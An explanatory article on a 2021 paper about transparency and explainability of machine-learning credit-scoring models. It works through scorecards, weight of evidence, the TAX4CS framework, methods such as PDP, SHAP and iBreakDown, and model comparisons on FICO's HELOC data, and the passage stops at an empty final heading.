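# Transparency, auditability and explainability in credit scoring: the 2021 paper by Bücker, Szepannek, Gosiewska and Biecek

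## What is the paper about, and why do banks still score applicants with simple models?

Credit scoring uses data to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and turns the estimate into a score that a lender uses in deciding whether to grant a loan. Most of these scores come from simple models of an old design, which assign points to each of a few variables. Newer machine-learning models often predict default better. But a bank has to explain its model to auditors and supervisors, and its refusals to the applicants it turns down, which is hard to do with a model that people can't interpret.

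*Transparency, auditability, and explainability of machine learning models in credit scoring* (2021), by Michael Bücker, Gero Szepannek, Alicja Gosiewska and Przemysław Biecek, proposed a way around this difficulty. Bücker was at FH Münster, Szepannek at the university of applied sciences in Stralsund, Gosiewska at Warsaw University of Technology and Biecek at the University of Warsaw. The work began as a talk, *Transparency of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, given in Edinburgh in August 2019. The University of Edinburgh Business School lists a fifth presenter, Mateusz Staniak. The talk's abstract describes a comparison of models using DALEX, Biecek's software for explaining predictive models. A free preprint followed on 29 September 2020. The *Journal of the Operational Research Society* published the article online on 21 June 2021 and then in volume 73, issue 1 (2022), pages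 70–90. The journal version is available only to subscribers.

Bücker et al. argue that banks keep to very simple models because regulators want transparency, and so miss what machine learning could give them. With the right explanation tools, they say, "a comparable degree of interpretability can be achieved" for complex models, which would keep their advantage in accuracy. This thesis hardly changed after the 2019 abstract, which already contains the quoted sentence. The preprint adds a framework, TAX4CS, which sets out who needs which explanation and when. The claim was already open to doubt in 2019. At the same Edinburgh conference, Oxley and McVittie (2019) asked in *Illuminating the Black Box* whether one popular explanation technique really explains a model, and answered "inconclusive".

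### Models and how lenders compare them

The simple model in question is usually logistic regression. Write *p* for the probability that an applicant defaults. The odds of default are then *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Logistic regression sets the logarithm of these odds equal to a weighted sum of facts about the applicant:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … 

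The *x*'s are facts about the applicant (income, card debt, missed payments), and the β's are weights that the analyst fits to records of past loans. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) explains that raising one *x* by one unit, with everything else held constant, multiplies the odds by e^β. This multiplier is the same for every applicant, which makes the model easy to read but also crude, since heavy card debt may mean something different for a person with a long clean record than for someone with little credit history.

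A black-box model can capture that difference, but nobody can see directly how it works. The usual example is gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, fitting each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. One of the boosted models in the preprint has 10,000 trees.

Lenders commonly compare models by their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Gini coefficient rescales the AUC as 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.80 is a Gini of 0.60. Both measure only ranking, so halving every predicted probability changes neither. In a later survey of scoring software, *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Open Source Scorecard Modelling* (2022), Szepannek cautions that the Gini a model can reach depends heavily on the data, so it makes sense to compare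 models only on the same data set.

### How an analyst builds a scorecard

A scorecard is a table that gives points for each range of each variable, and the applicant's score is the sum. In a small example from *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026), an applicant who has never paid 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, one who has done so once gets −13, and one who has done so twice or more gets −29. The points are usually derived from a logistic regression, and most of the work goes into preparing its inputs.

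The analyst begins by dividing each variable into ranges. The preprint's scorecard uses public data from the scoring company FICO on people who applied for home equity credit lines. Bücker and colleagues used an algorithm that kept splitting each variable into smaller ranges as long as each new split improved the separation of defaulters from non-defaulters by at least 5%. Then, by hand, they merged very small ranges with their neighbours, as well as ranges where the default rate moved the wrong way. For example, the default rate broke the trend in the variable for months since the last missed payment, so they merged two of its ranges because FICO's rules for the data required a steady trend.

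Checking by hand is slow, but it catches errors that no statistic shows. The preprint gives the example of a bank that often asked for a second debtor when the first looked weak. Loans with two debtors would then show more defaults in the bank's records, and a model fitted to those records would raise an applicant's score when the second debtor drops out. A person checking the ranges one variable at a time might notice this.

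In one comparison, building a scorecard by hand sacrificed little accuracy. Poretschkin and Naeven built two scorecards on a public data set of 150,000 borrowers, one with automatic cuts and automatic choice of variables, the other by hand. The automatic scorecard had an AUC of 0.852 and the manual one 0.850. The gap was somewhat wider on average precision, a measure that gives lower scores when defaults are rare, with 0.374 for the automatic scorecard and 0.360 for the manual one. Both gaps are small, but the data had only ten variables, and manual work gets harder as the number grows.

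Next, each range gets a number, its weight of evidence (WOE):

WOE = ln(share of defaulters in the range / share of non-defaulters in the range)

Take the variable ExternalRiskEstimate, a summary risk rating in which higher is safer. A third of the applicants in the preprint's table have a rating of 67.1 or less, and 78% of them defaulted, against 52% of the whole sample. It follows that about half of all defaulters fall in this range but only about 15% of non-defaulters, a ratio of roughly 3.3, and the WOE is about 1.2. (Some writers put the non-defaulters on top. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) does so, which flips the sign.)

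The analyst then fits the logistic regression to these WOE values in place of the raw variables, adding variables for as long as each still contributes something new. Sixteen ended up in the preprint's scorecard. Last comes the scaling to points, which is a matter of convention. Bücker and colleagues chose a scale on which 500 points means odds of 50 to 1 that the applicant will repay, and every 20 points doubles the odds:

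odds of repaying = 50 × 2^((score − 500)/20)

On this scale, one unit of log-odds is worth 20/ln 2, or about 29 points. If the risk rating were the only variable in the model, a WOE of 1.2 would therefore lower an applicant's score by about 34 points. In the table, the deduction is only 11 points because the other fifteen variables already contain much of the same information.

### One applicant, worked through

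Every applicant starts at 385 points. The applicant in this example has a poor risk rating, a long credit history (AverageMInFile, the average age of the accounts in months) and heavy card debt (NetFractionRevolvingBurden, the balance as a percentage of the credit limit). The other thirteen variables are assumed to cancel out. The right-hand column shows the same applicant with light card debt.

| | Heavy card debt | Light card debt |
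|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 385 | 385 |
| ExternalRiskEstimate at most 67.1 | −11 | −11 |
| AverageMInFile above 80.4 | +8 | +8 |
| NetFractionRevolvingBurden | −13 (above 59.4) | +8 (at most 26.3) |
| **Score** | **369** | **390** |
| Odds of repaying | 0.53 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Probability of default | about 65% | about 48% |

These probabilities look alarming because more than half of the people in FICO's data defaulted; even the starting score of 385 corresponds to about 52%. More importantly, the table shows the reasons for the score. Card debt and the risk rating lowered this applicant's score, the long history raised it, and a loan officer can work out by hand and tell the applicant that light card debt would add 21 points. The table also shows oddities. An applicant with 12 or 13 revolving accounts carrying a balance loses 25 points, while one with 14 or more loses only 9. Each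 of these ranges holds about 1% of the sample, so the difference may well be noise, but any auditor who reads the table can ask about it.

The table still doesn't show which reason for refusal comes first. Bücker and colleagues compare an applicant's points on each variable with the sample average. Card debt then comes first, at about 13 points below average, followed by the risk rating at 11. Compared with the best possible range for each variable, however, the applicant loses more points on the risk rating (25) than on card debt (21). Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, make the general point that a reason for refusal depends on whom one compares the applicant with.

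They also describe a limit of the WOE value, which is assigned to a range rather than to a person. Someone using 85% of their available credit gets the same value whether they have a fifteen-year record with no missed payments or a two-year record with recently overdue bills. The regression weights account for the other variables in the overall score, but they do not make the value for card debt more specific to the applicant.

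### Why logistic regression persists

Bücker and colleagues call logistic regression the "gold standard" of the industry. One of the three reasons they give for its continued use is that auditors know it and are used to interpreting it. That depends partly on the auditors' experience, so it could change as they get used to other models.

Simple models also help with monitoring. Regulation requires banks to keep checking a model after it goes into use, and with logistic regression they can check each variable separately. Szepannek's survey describes the standard check, the population stability index, which compares how applicants were distributed across ranges of values when the model was developed with how recent applicants are distributed. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the population is stable and one above 0.25 means it has shifted. If the index for card debt jumps,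 the analyst knows to look at the points assigned to card debt.

The third reason is that, according to the preprint, people have a right to an explanation of decisions about them. A score that is a sum of separate effects is easy to explain because it can be broken down into those effects. Of the three reasons, this is the most closely tied to the mathematics, because if the effect of card debt depends on everything else in the file, there is no single number of points to report for it.

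Bücker and colleagues argue, however, that if a model ranks borrowers less well than it could, the bank either suffers more defaults or holds larger reserves against them. A scorecard can follow a curved relationship between one variable and default, because each range of the variable has its own points, but it misses patterns that involve several variables at once. Building one by hand also becomes error-prone when there are many variables. The preprint does not estimate the loss. Schwartz and colleagues cite work by Alonso and Carbó suggesting that machine learning could cut the capital that regulators require by 12.4% to 17%. That would be a lot of money for a large bank, but the estimate may not apply to another bank's loans.

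Schwartz and colleagues describe logistic regression and related models as dominant in default modelling, and Poretschkin and Naeven in 2026 still find scorecards widely deployed and accepted by regulators. Estimates of how many banks use AI for credit scoring differ. Schwartz and colleagues quote a European Banking Authority figure of 54% of European banks in November 2024. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), from the European Central Bank (ECB), suggests a much lower share, at least among the large banks the ECB supervises. The ten banks in its sample made up about 67% of those with AI credit scoring in production, which implies around fifteen out of some 110. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is unclear whether logistic regression itself counts as AI under European law. The banks in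 the ECB's sample mostly use models built from decision trees, and many run them alongside the older tools, at least at first, partly for added assurance that they can explain the result.

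## How does the paper's framework turn regulators' demands into explanations of a model?

TAX4CS starts with the people who may demand an explanation, then turns to statistical methods. Bücker and colleagues take the demands from four documents. None mentions a method for explaining a model, and only the one from the European Banking Authority (EBA) deals specifically with credit risk, so the authors had to do a fair amount of interpreting.

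### What regulators ask for

The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) cover how banks estimate the probability that a borrower defaults (PD) and the share of the loan they then lose (LGD). Under the guidelines, a bank should choose its risk drivers, the variables in the model, using both statistical evidence and the views of business experts on why each variable should matter and how much it adds. Banks should also check whether the variables contribute "in line with their economic meaning" and document any human judgement that goes into the model. The guidelines, which the EBA still lists as in force, apply to the internal models banks use to calculate their required capital. Banks also use these models to rate credit applicants, but the guidelines don't cover lenders without such a model.

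In a 2017 report on machine learning in finance, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, said a firm should be able to produce evidence of the theory behind a model, its behaviour and key assumptions, its input data, its calculations, and its code. Bücker and colleagues treat the calculations and code as a matter of good documentation. They argue that the other three call for global explanations, which describe how a model behaves overall. The source is a little weaker than the preprint suggests, because the FSB was summarising 2011 principles on operational risk from the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, in a passage mostly about algorithmic trading. Still, the idea that an outsider should be able to check and rebuild a model applies just as well to credit scoring.

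Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists the exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Even then the person keeps certain safeguards, including the right to have a human step in, to put their own view and to contest the decision. Article 22 itself does not mention an explanation, and some legal scholars doubted early on that the GDPR contains a right to one. Bücker and colleagues assume that it does, and conclude that a bank must be able to explain every decision and identify the applicant's most adverse characteristics. This conclusion is reasonable even without such a right, since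 it is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the reasons. To meet this requirement, a bank needs local explanations, which each account for one prediction.

The last document is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group. Bücker and colleagues select human oversight, transparency and accountability from its seven requirements. The transparency requirement includes suiting explanations to the person who receives them. This point most influenced the design of TAX4CS, because a developer looking for errors and an applicant looking for reasons need different explanations.

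### The four steps

A bank that follows TAX4CS first lists the stakeholders: its data scientists, internal and external auditors, regulators, customers and anyone else the model affects. Next, it maps the model's life cycle and marks when each stakeholder takes part. Developers are busiest at the start, auditors get involved once the model exists, and regular monitoring follows. The EBA's version of this cycle has seven stages and includes independent validation and, where necessary, approval by the supervisor.

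The bank then writes down what each stakeholder needs at each stage. The preprint gives only a few examples. An auditor should be able to check every stage of development, and a credit officer should understand the main features behind a decision. For the credit officer, the preprint cites the right to express a view and contest the decision. Article 22 gives that right to the applicant, but the officer can hardly respond to a challenge without the same information. The bank chooses methods only in the last step.

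To help with that choice, Bücker and colleagues arrange the methods in a pyramid, with global methods on one side and local ones on the other. At the top is a single number, and each level below gives more detail, so stakeholders can stop at the level they need. The pyramid grew out of several attempts to organize the many methods available. In the February 2020 blog post *DALEX v 1.0 and the Explanatory Model Analysis*, Biecek called it "a triangular version of the periodic table". His version also has a level for studying the model's errors.

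The preprint links the FSB's demands to the global side and Article 22 to the local side, but its text does not go through the levels one by one. A plausible match is:

| Level | Whole model | One applicant | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well the model ranks borrowers it has not seen (AUC) | The predicted probability of default | Developers and auditors, as part of the FSB's evidence |
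| Contributions | How much performance falls when one variable's values are shuffled (permutation importance) | How many points of the prediction each variable accounts for (break-down, SHAP, LIME) | Business experts reviewing risk drivers (EBA); credit officers and applicants (Article 22) |
| What-if curves | The average prediction as one variable changes (partial dependence plot, PDP) | One applicant's prediction as one variable changes (ceteris paribus profile) | Auditors and supervisors checking economic sense (EBA, FSB); applicants contesting a refusal (Article 22) |

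### Explaining the whole model

An invented model with two variables is enough to show how the methods work. It predicts default from whether an applicant has late payments and whether they use a lot of their card limit. The four combinations are equally common, so applicants with one problem are no more or less likely to have the other.

| Predicted default | Low card use | High card use |
|---|---|---|
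| No late payments | 10% | 20% |
| Late payments | 20% | 60% |

The mean prediction is 27.5%. Either problem alone adds 10 percentage points to the risk, but the two together add 50. This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

At the top of the pyramid is performance. If the predictions match the true default rates, this model's AUC is about 0.74.

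To measure permutation importance, the analyst shuffles one variable's values among the applicants, which destroys its information, and measures performance again:

importance of variable *j* = *L*(*f*, *X*, *y*) − *L*(*f*, *X*\**ʲ*, *y*)

Here *f* is the model, *X* the table of applicants, *y* the record of who defaulted, *L* a performance measure such as the AUC, and *X*\**ʲ* the same table with column *j* shuffled. If the analyst shuffles late payments, the AUC drops to about 0.62, so the importance of late payments is about 0.12. Card use has the same importance because the example is symmetrical. Bücker and colleagues warn that this measures a variable's importance when all the others remain in the model. If two variables hold similar information, the model can rely on either one, and both may look unimportant. For the scorecard they used a simpler measure, the difference between the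 highest and lowest number of points a variable can give.

Permutation importance does not show whether a variable raises or lowers the risk. For that there is the PDP:

PD*ᵢ*(*z*) = E[*f*(*x*|*ⁱ* = *z*)]

The expression *x*|*ⁱ* = *z* stands for an applicant with variable *i* set to *z* and all other variables unchanged, and E is the average over all applicants. If nobody had late payments, half of the applicants would have a prediction of 10% and half 20%, for an average of 15%. If everybody had them, the predictions would be 20% and 60%, for an average of 40%. The PDP therefore rises by 25 percentage points.

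A business expert can compare such a curve with their own experience. If predicted risk fell as late payments increased, Bücker and colleagues would see a sign that the model might be poorly suited to its task. They also recommend comparing the curves of several models. If only one model's curve has a particular bend, that model may have found a real pattern or fitted noise in a few extreme cases.

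But a rise of 25 points is not true of anyone in the example. For applicants with low card use, late payments raise the prediction from 10% to 20%. For those with high card use, it goes from 20% to 60%. These are ceteris paribus profiles, from the Latin for "other things being equal":

CP*ᵢ*(*x*, *z*) = *f*(*x*|*ⁱ* = *z*)

An individual profile uses the same formula as the PDP, without the average. If the model just adds up the effects of the variables, all the individual profiles are parallel and the PDP represents them all well. If variables interact, it may not, so the preprint also plots the profiles of ten applicants.

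### Explaining one decision

Suppose an applicant with both problems is refused. The prediction is 60%, which is 32.5 points above the mean, and a local explanation divides those points between the two variables.

Break-down does this one variable at a time. It starts from the mean prediction, gives everybody this applicant's value for one variable, records the change, and goes on to the next. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, define the contribution of variable *i*, after a set *J* of variables already fixed, as

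Δ(*i* | *J*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *J* and *i* fixed] − E[*f*(*X*) | *J* fixed]

If late payments are fixed first, the average rises from 27.5% to 40%, so they get 12.5 points. Fixing card use then raises it from 40% to 60%, so card use gets 20 points. In the opposite order, card use gets 12.5 points and late payments get 20, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

SHAP removes the dependence on order by averaging. It takes its formula from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint gain among the players. Gosiewska and Biecek prove that a SHAP value is the average of the break-down contributions over all possible orders *v*:

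φ*ⱼ* = (1/*p*!) × Σ*ᵥ* Δ(*j* | variables before *j* in *v*)

Here *p* is the number of variables. The example has two orders, so late payments get (12.5 + 20)/2 = 16.25 points, and card use gets the same. The 23 variables in the FICO data can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10²² ways. Gosiewska and Biecek's procedure averages over a random sample of these orders.

In both methods, the contributions and the mean add up to the prediction, which Bücker and colleagues consider desirable. LIME lacks this property. It generates artificial applicants similar to the real one, gets the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving the closest cases the most weight. If all four groups in the example had equal weight, the linear model would add 25 points for each problem and predict 52.5% for an applicant with both, while the real model predicts 60%. Giving similar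 applicants more weight narrows the gap but does not close it. Gosiewska and Biecek add that the result depends on how the analyst defines "similar".

Applicants are most likely to ask what would happen if they had no late payments, and none of these contributions shows that. The ceteris paribus profile shows that a clean record would lower the applicant's risk from 60% to 20%, whereas someone told that late payments account for 16 points might expect it to fall only to about 44%. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on these methods, Biecek and Burzykowski set out two separate requirements. People should be able to find out which variables affect a prediction and how much, and also how the prediction would change if the inputs changed.

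Local explanations also help the bank's own developers, who can look up the model's worst errors and see which variables led to them.

### Why model-agnostic tools, and why iBreakDown

All the methods in the pyramid are model-agnostic: they need only a model's inputs and outputs. A bank that is thinking of replacing its scorecard needs such methods to compare the old model with its challengers on the same measurements, though Bücker and colleagues acknowledge that tools for one type of model can be very powerful because they use its structure. Biecek (2018) had already built software for such comparisons, called *DALEX*. The user supplies a model, some data and a function that returns predictions, and DALEX produces the same kinds of plot for any model. Version 1.0, from 2020, follows the levels of the pyramid, and the user can switch from break-down to SHAP by changing one setting.

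For the boosted model with 10,000 trees, Bücker and colleagues chose iBreakDown, an extension of break-down that identifies interactions between variables. It first calculates the effect of each variable alone, then of each pair, and subtracts the single effects from the pair's effect. In the invented example, the pair's effect is 60 − 27.5 = 32.5 points and each variable's own effect is 12.5, which leaves 7.5 for the interaction. The method then ranks the effects by size. If an interaction ranks above the separate effects of its two variables, the chart shows the pair as a single bar.

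Gosiewska and Biecek use a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* to show why this can matter. For a two-year-old boy in second class, plain break-down shows second class as either a disadvantage of 6.6 points or an advantage of 48, depending on the order. iBreakDown combines age and class. But it would change nothing in the invented credit example, because 7.5 is less than 12.5. The chart would show two separate bars, and which is longer would still depend on the order.

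The preprint says it prefers iBreakDown to LIME and SHAP because iBreakDown includes a stability check. The analyst repeats the explanation with the variables in many random orders and plots how much each contribution varies. For late payments in the example, the range would be 12.5 to 20 points. The average over the random orders is an estimate of the SHAP value, so iBreakDown is less of an alternative to SHAP than it sounds. But the analyst also gets the range, which reveals an interaction that a single figure would hide.

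Gosiewska and Biecek explained 5,600 predictions from models on 28 public data sets and say that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to only about 36%. On the one data set about credit, the method found interactions in 13 to 17 of every 50 explanations, depending on the model, excluding models that could not contain any. Across all the data sets, it also wrongly reported interactions in about 15% of the explanations of models that had none by design, which Gosiewska and Biecek attribute to correlations in the data. According to the textbook's chapter *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, the method uses no formal test of significance, so it may go wrong on small samples.

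### What the framework leaves to judgment

TAX4CS has no threshold for an adequate explanation. It does not specify how steady a contribution must be before a bank may give it as a reason for refusal, or how many reasons are enough. In the invented example, a bank could name either late payments or card use as the main reason and support it with a break-down chart. Biecek defends this openness in a 2020 post, arguing that nobody has a precise definition of "interpretable". He thinks it is better to explore a model step by step, which sometimes leads to more doubt about it. That is sensible advice for an analyst, but it also means there is no agreed measure behind the preprint's central claim that complex models can reach a "comparable degree" of interpretability.

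The preprint gives fairness little space. It repeats the FSB's warning that a model may learn combinations of characteristics that stand in for race or gender, and it assigns the search for systematic discrimination to the global side of the pyramid. But none of the methods there compares how the model treats different groups. A PDP for a variable that stands in for race might look sensible. The Commission's guidelines require non-discrimination and fairness, but this is not one of the three requirements that Bücker and colleagues build on.

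Bücker and colleagues also say little about causation, though their example of the bank that asked weak applicants for a second debtor shows the problem. A PDP would describe that bank's model correctly, but a loan officer who released the second debtor because of the curve would make the bank's loans less safe. They cite work by Zhao and Hastie showing that a PDP can reveal cause and effect under certain assumptions. Roughly, the model's other variables must include whatever influenced both the variable in question and the outcome. Here that means the reasons the bank doubted the first debtor. If those doubts came from an interview and were never recorded, no method in the pyramid can recover them.

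## How accurate were the models, and how much do their explanations show?

In the preprint's test, complex models were barely more accurate than the scorecard, and the most accurate model was a form of logistic regression. Bücker and colleagues used FICO's public data on 10,459 customers who had asked for home equity lines of credit (HELOCs) of $5,000 to $150,000, which are loans secured on the borrower's house. The data contain 23 variables on each customer from credit bureau records. The models predicted whether the customer would be more than 90 days overdue at any point within 24 months.

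More than half of the customers defaulted, a rate no bank could sustain. According to Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, the records come from a group preselected for being at risk of default, by a rule that FICO did not publish. Results on this group may not apply to all of a bank's applicants, many of whom are obviously safe.

### The comparison on FICO's data

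Bücker and colleagues randomly assigned 75% of the customers (7,844) to a training set for building and tuning the models, and kept the other 2,615 for testing. Banks usually also test a model on customers from a later period, but that is not possible with the HELOC data.

The baseline was the 16-variable scorecard. The paper compared it with two versions of gradient boosting (one of them XGBoost), two versions of random forests, which average many decision trees grown separately, and a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates defaulters from the rest. It also tested three models similar to the scorecard: plain logistic regression, an elastic net, which shrinks the weights to avoid fitting noise, and logistic regression with splines. Two automated systems, H2O and MLJAR, tried many models, with H2O running for up to eight hours. The other models got none of the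 manual preparation that went into the scorecard.

The spline regression had the highest AUC on both the training and test data. For each of 13 continuous variables, this model uses a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, instead of a straight line. The preprint shows the AUCs in a chart and gives only one value in the text, a 1 − AUC of 0.25 for the boosted model with 10,000 trees, which means an AUC of about 0.75.

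That is low for these data. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski reached about 0.80 with both random forests and XGBoost in *Heloc credits*. Tuning may be part of the reason, since Bücker and colleagues tuned only the number of trees in the weaker model. But they tuned five settings of XGBoost, and neither it nor the automated systems clearly outperformed the scorecard, so one badly tuned model doesn't explain the close result.

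Bücker and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that machine-learning techniques "keep their ability to improve predictive power". The case study supports this only weakly, because the gain was slight and the best-performing model, a spline regression, is hardly a black box. It adds up one curve per variable, so a bank could print and read the curves without any model-agnostic tools. Bücker and colleagues are more careful in the closing summary, where they call the scorecard's performance surprisingly good and advise banks to try models of different complexity each time to see whether the extra complexity is worth it.

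Gosiewska and Biecek had already found such a result in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering* (2020), where they questioned the "common myth" that complex models outperform linear ones. On a well-known set of German loans, plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.79 and tuned boosted trees 0.78. However, each tree made only one split, so the boosted model could not capture interactions, and complex models sometimes performed much better on other kinds of data. They also wrote that in many applications it is "better to train a transparent, interpretable model" than to explain a complex one.

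### Rudin's objection and FICO's challenge

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and the best-known advocate of this view, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, apply the argument to lending. An explanation produced afterwards for a black box may not match what the model actually calculates, and two such explanations can conflict. They give the example of a customer whom a credit agency praises for using little credit but also warns about having fewer than five open accounts. The customer can't tell from these explanations whether to open more accounts, but would know if they could see how the score is calculated.

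Their alternative combines ten small regression models, each covering a group of related variables, into one overall risk score. It scores every variable using thresholds. For the external risk rating, where a higher number means lower risk, the model adds 0.782 if the rating is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. It then subtracts 1.094 for everyone who has a rating. A customer rated 33 is below all four thresholds and gets 1.799, while one rated 78 is below only the last and gets −0.326. The amount added for a threshold is never negative, so a better rating can't make a customer look riskier.

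Chen and colleagues also use a model-agnostic method to produce short summaries, for example that the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose accounts were on average less than 48 months old. So Rudin's team uses such tools too, but only to point out patterns in a model that people can already read.

This model was an entry in the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, for which FICO released the HELOC data in 2018. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's earlier account, argues that most algorithms perform almost equally well on data like these, where each variable is meaningful in itself. The other prize-winners' results are mostly consistent with this. The winning team searched for the best possible set of simple rules. The second-place team designed visual explanations for black-box models, but its most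 accurate model was a linear support vector machine, which beat more complex models such as random forests. FICO nevertheless announced that the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable".

When FICO chose the winner, it considered how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who was not shown the model's prediction, and how long that person needed to go through them. Bücker and colleagues did no such test. They based their claim of comparable interpretability on their own reading of the charts.

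Bücker and his colleagues accept Rudin's point that nobody should assume complex models are better. They defend their framework by saying it lets a bank examine whether a model is suitable, which matters even if the model is easy to read. They also think the HELOC data were unusually favourable to the scorecard, because the table was simple and an analyst had prepared it thoroughly. They expect that as lenders start to use payment records and other outside sources, the number of variables will grow, preparing them by hand will become too expensive, and the advantages of machine learning will become clear.

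### Does richer data favour machine learning?

Biecek and Gosiewska also worked on *Enabling Machine Learning Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Biecek, Chlebus and colleagues, 2021), which used over 5 million records of lending companies' clients from the Polish Credit Bureau, with 1,729 variables. The bureau paid for part of the research. Unlike the HELOC data, these records have dates, so the team could also test the models on clients from the last three months of the sample, whom they had left out of the training data. The table shows the Gini coefficients.

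| Model | Training data | Test data, same period | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Boosted trees | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression with WOE | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| XGBoost | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Plain logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The boosted trees beat the WOE regression, the kind used in scorecards, by three Gini points (1.5 points of AUC) on later data. That could be worth a lot to a large lender. But XGBoost did worse than the WOE regression, so machine learning did not always produce a better model. The random forest led the WOE regression by 11 points on clients from the same period, but most of that lead was gone three months later, which shows that testing only on same-period clients can be misleading. The HELOC study could not have detected such a decline because it split its data at random.

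The Polish study is also an imperfect test of the argument about richer data, which was that an analyst would struggle to prepare so many variables by hand. Before comparing the models, the team used XGBoost to pick out 81 promising variables, then cut these to 63 with a simple statistical filter. The logistic regressions therefore started with variables that XGBoost had already selected, which probably narrowed the gap between them and the machine learning models. But XGBoost may have chosen variables that suit trees, which would widen the gap.

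It also suggests a compromise, in which machine learning chooses the variables and a readable model makes the prediction. Schwartz and colleagues tried this in 2025 on loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform, training on loans made up to July 2015 and testing on later ones. With all 87 variables, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.665 and XGBoost 0.669. The best model, at 0.674, was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each variable from many small trees and can add terms for pairs of variables. Reducing it to the ten most important variables barely lowered its AUC. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune the full models extensively, so XGBoost might have done better with more tuning.

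Interactions between variables, which are supposed to give complex models their advantage, hardly mattered here. Including terms for up to nine pairs of variables improved the results by at most 0.4%. One of these terms implied that people with high incomes and small loans default more often than people with low incomes and large loans, which makes no financial sense.

Alcarva's *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (July 2026) found a much bigger gain on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. The network also widened the disparity between a disadvantaged group and other applicants. The disparate-impact ratio, which is the group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of other applicants, was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the network, where 1 would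 mean equal rates. Training designed to reduce the disparity raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, still well above that of logistic regression.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of data. Melsom, Vennerød and colleagues, in *Explainable artificial intelligence for credit scoring in banking*, found that boosted trees raised the AUC by only 1% over a standard logistic regression at a Norwegian bank, but raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 19%. The second measure depends on how many of the customers a model flags as risky actually default, and it is more sensitive than the AUC when defaults are rare. Bücker and colleagues reported only the AUC, and defaults were common in their data.

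The argument about richer data is therefore plausible for some lenders, but having many variables does not guarantee XGBoost an advantage. It had almost none with Lending Club's 87 variables. A bank can only find out which kind of model predicts better by testing both on its own later customers.

### What the explanations revealed

The boosted HELOC model relied most on ExternalRiskEstimate, the external risk rating. When Bücker and colleagues shuffled its values, 1 − AUC rose from 0.25 to over 0.28. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski also found it to be the most important variable in their XGBoost model, with about nine times the importance of the next one, card debt. They could reproduce the rating from the other variables with an average error of 5.5%. The rating is itself a credit score, so telling customers that their score was low because their rating was low explains little. Kurzelewski and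 Radzikowski therefore preferred a model without it, in which card debt, the share of accounts never overdue and the time since the last missed payment became the most important variables.

Permutation importance was useful here because it exposed a problem with the data that a developer could fix. Comparing the boosted model with the scorecard is harder, because for the scorecard Bücker and colleagues looked only at each variable's range of points. By that measure the share of instalment loans, with 33 points, ranks above the risk rating, with 25, but only because about 1% of customers lose 29 points. For everyone else, the instalment variable makes a difference of at most 12 points. Permutation importance would have given such a rare case little weight, and Bücker and colleagues could have applied it to the scorecard too.

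The PDPs for the risk rating allow a fairer comparison. In the scorecard, the support vector machine and the spline regression, predicted risk fell steadily as the rating improved. The boosted model's curve changed direction at the edges. The plot doesn't show whether that is a real pattern or noise, but it does show that the model broke FICO's requirement that risk fall as this rating improves. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski avoided the problem by building the required directions into their XGBoost model, so their PDPs only confirmed what they had already imposed.

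Bücker et al. had less success with advice for customers. When they changed the variable that SHAP ranked as most important for a customer, the prediction sometimes stayed the same. In other cases, a small change altered the whole explanation. Some variables also can't change alone. A customer who takes out a new loan to improve the share of accounts paid on time also creates a recent credit inquiry, which may count against them.

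Biecek and colleagues had a different problem in Poland, where the bureau had hidden what the variables meant. They could show that the boosted trees and the WOE regression responded to one important variable in nearly the same way, which is somewhat reassuring about the trees, but they could not check whether the response made business sense. Their sample advice to customers is to use less of their existing credit and to apply for a card or loan to build a history. A customer might find this as confusing as the credit agency messages Chen and colleagues complain about.

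### How much of a model fits in a plot

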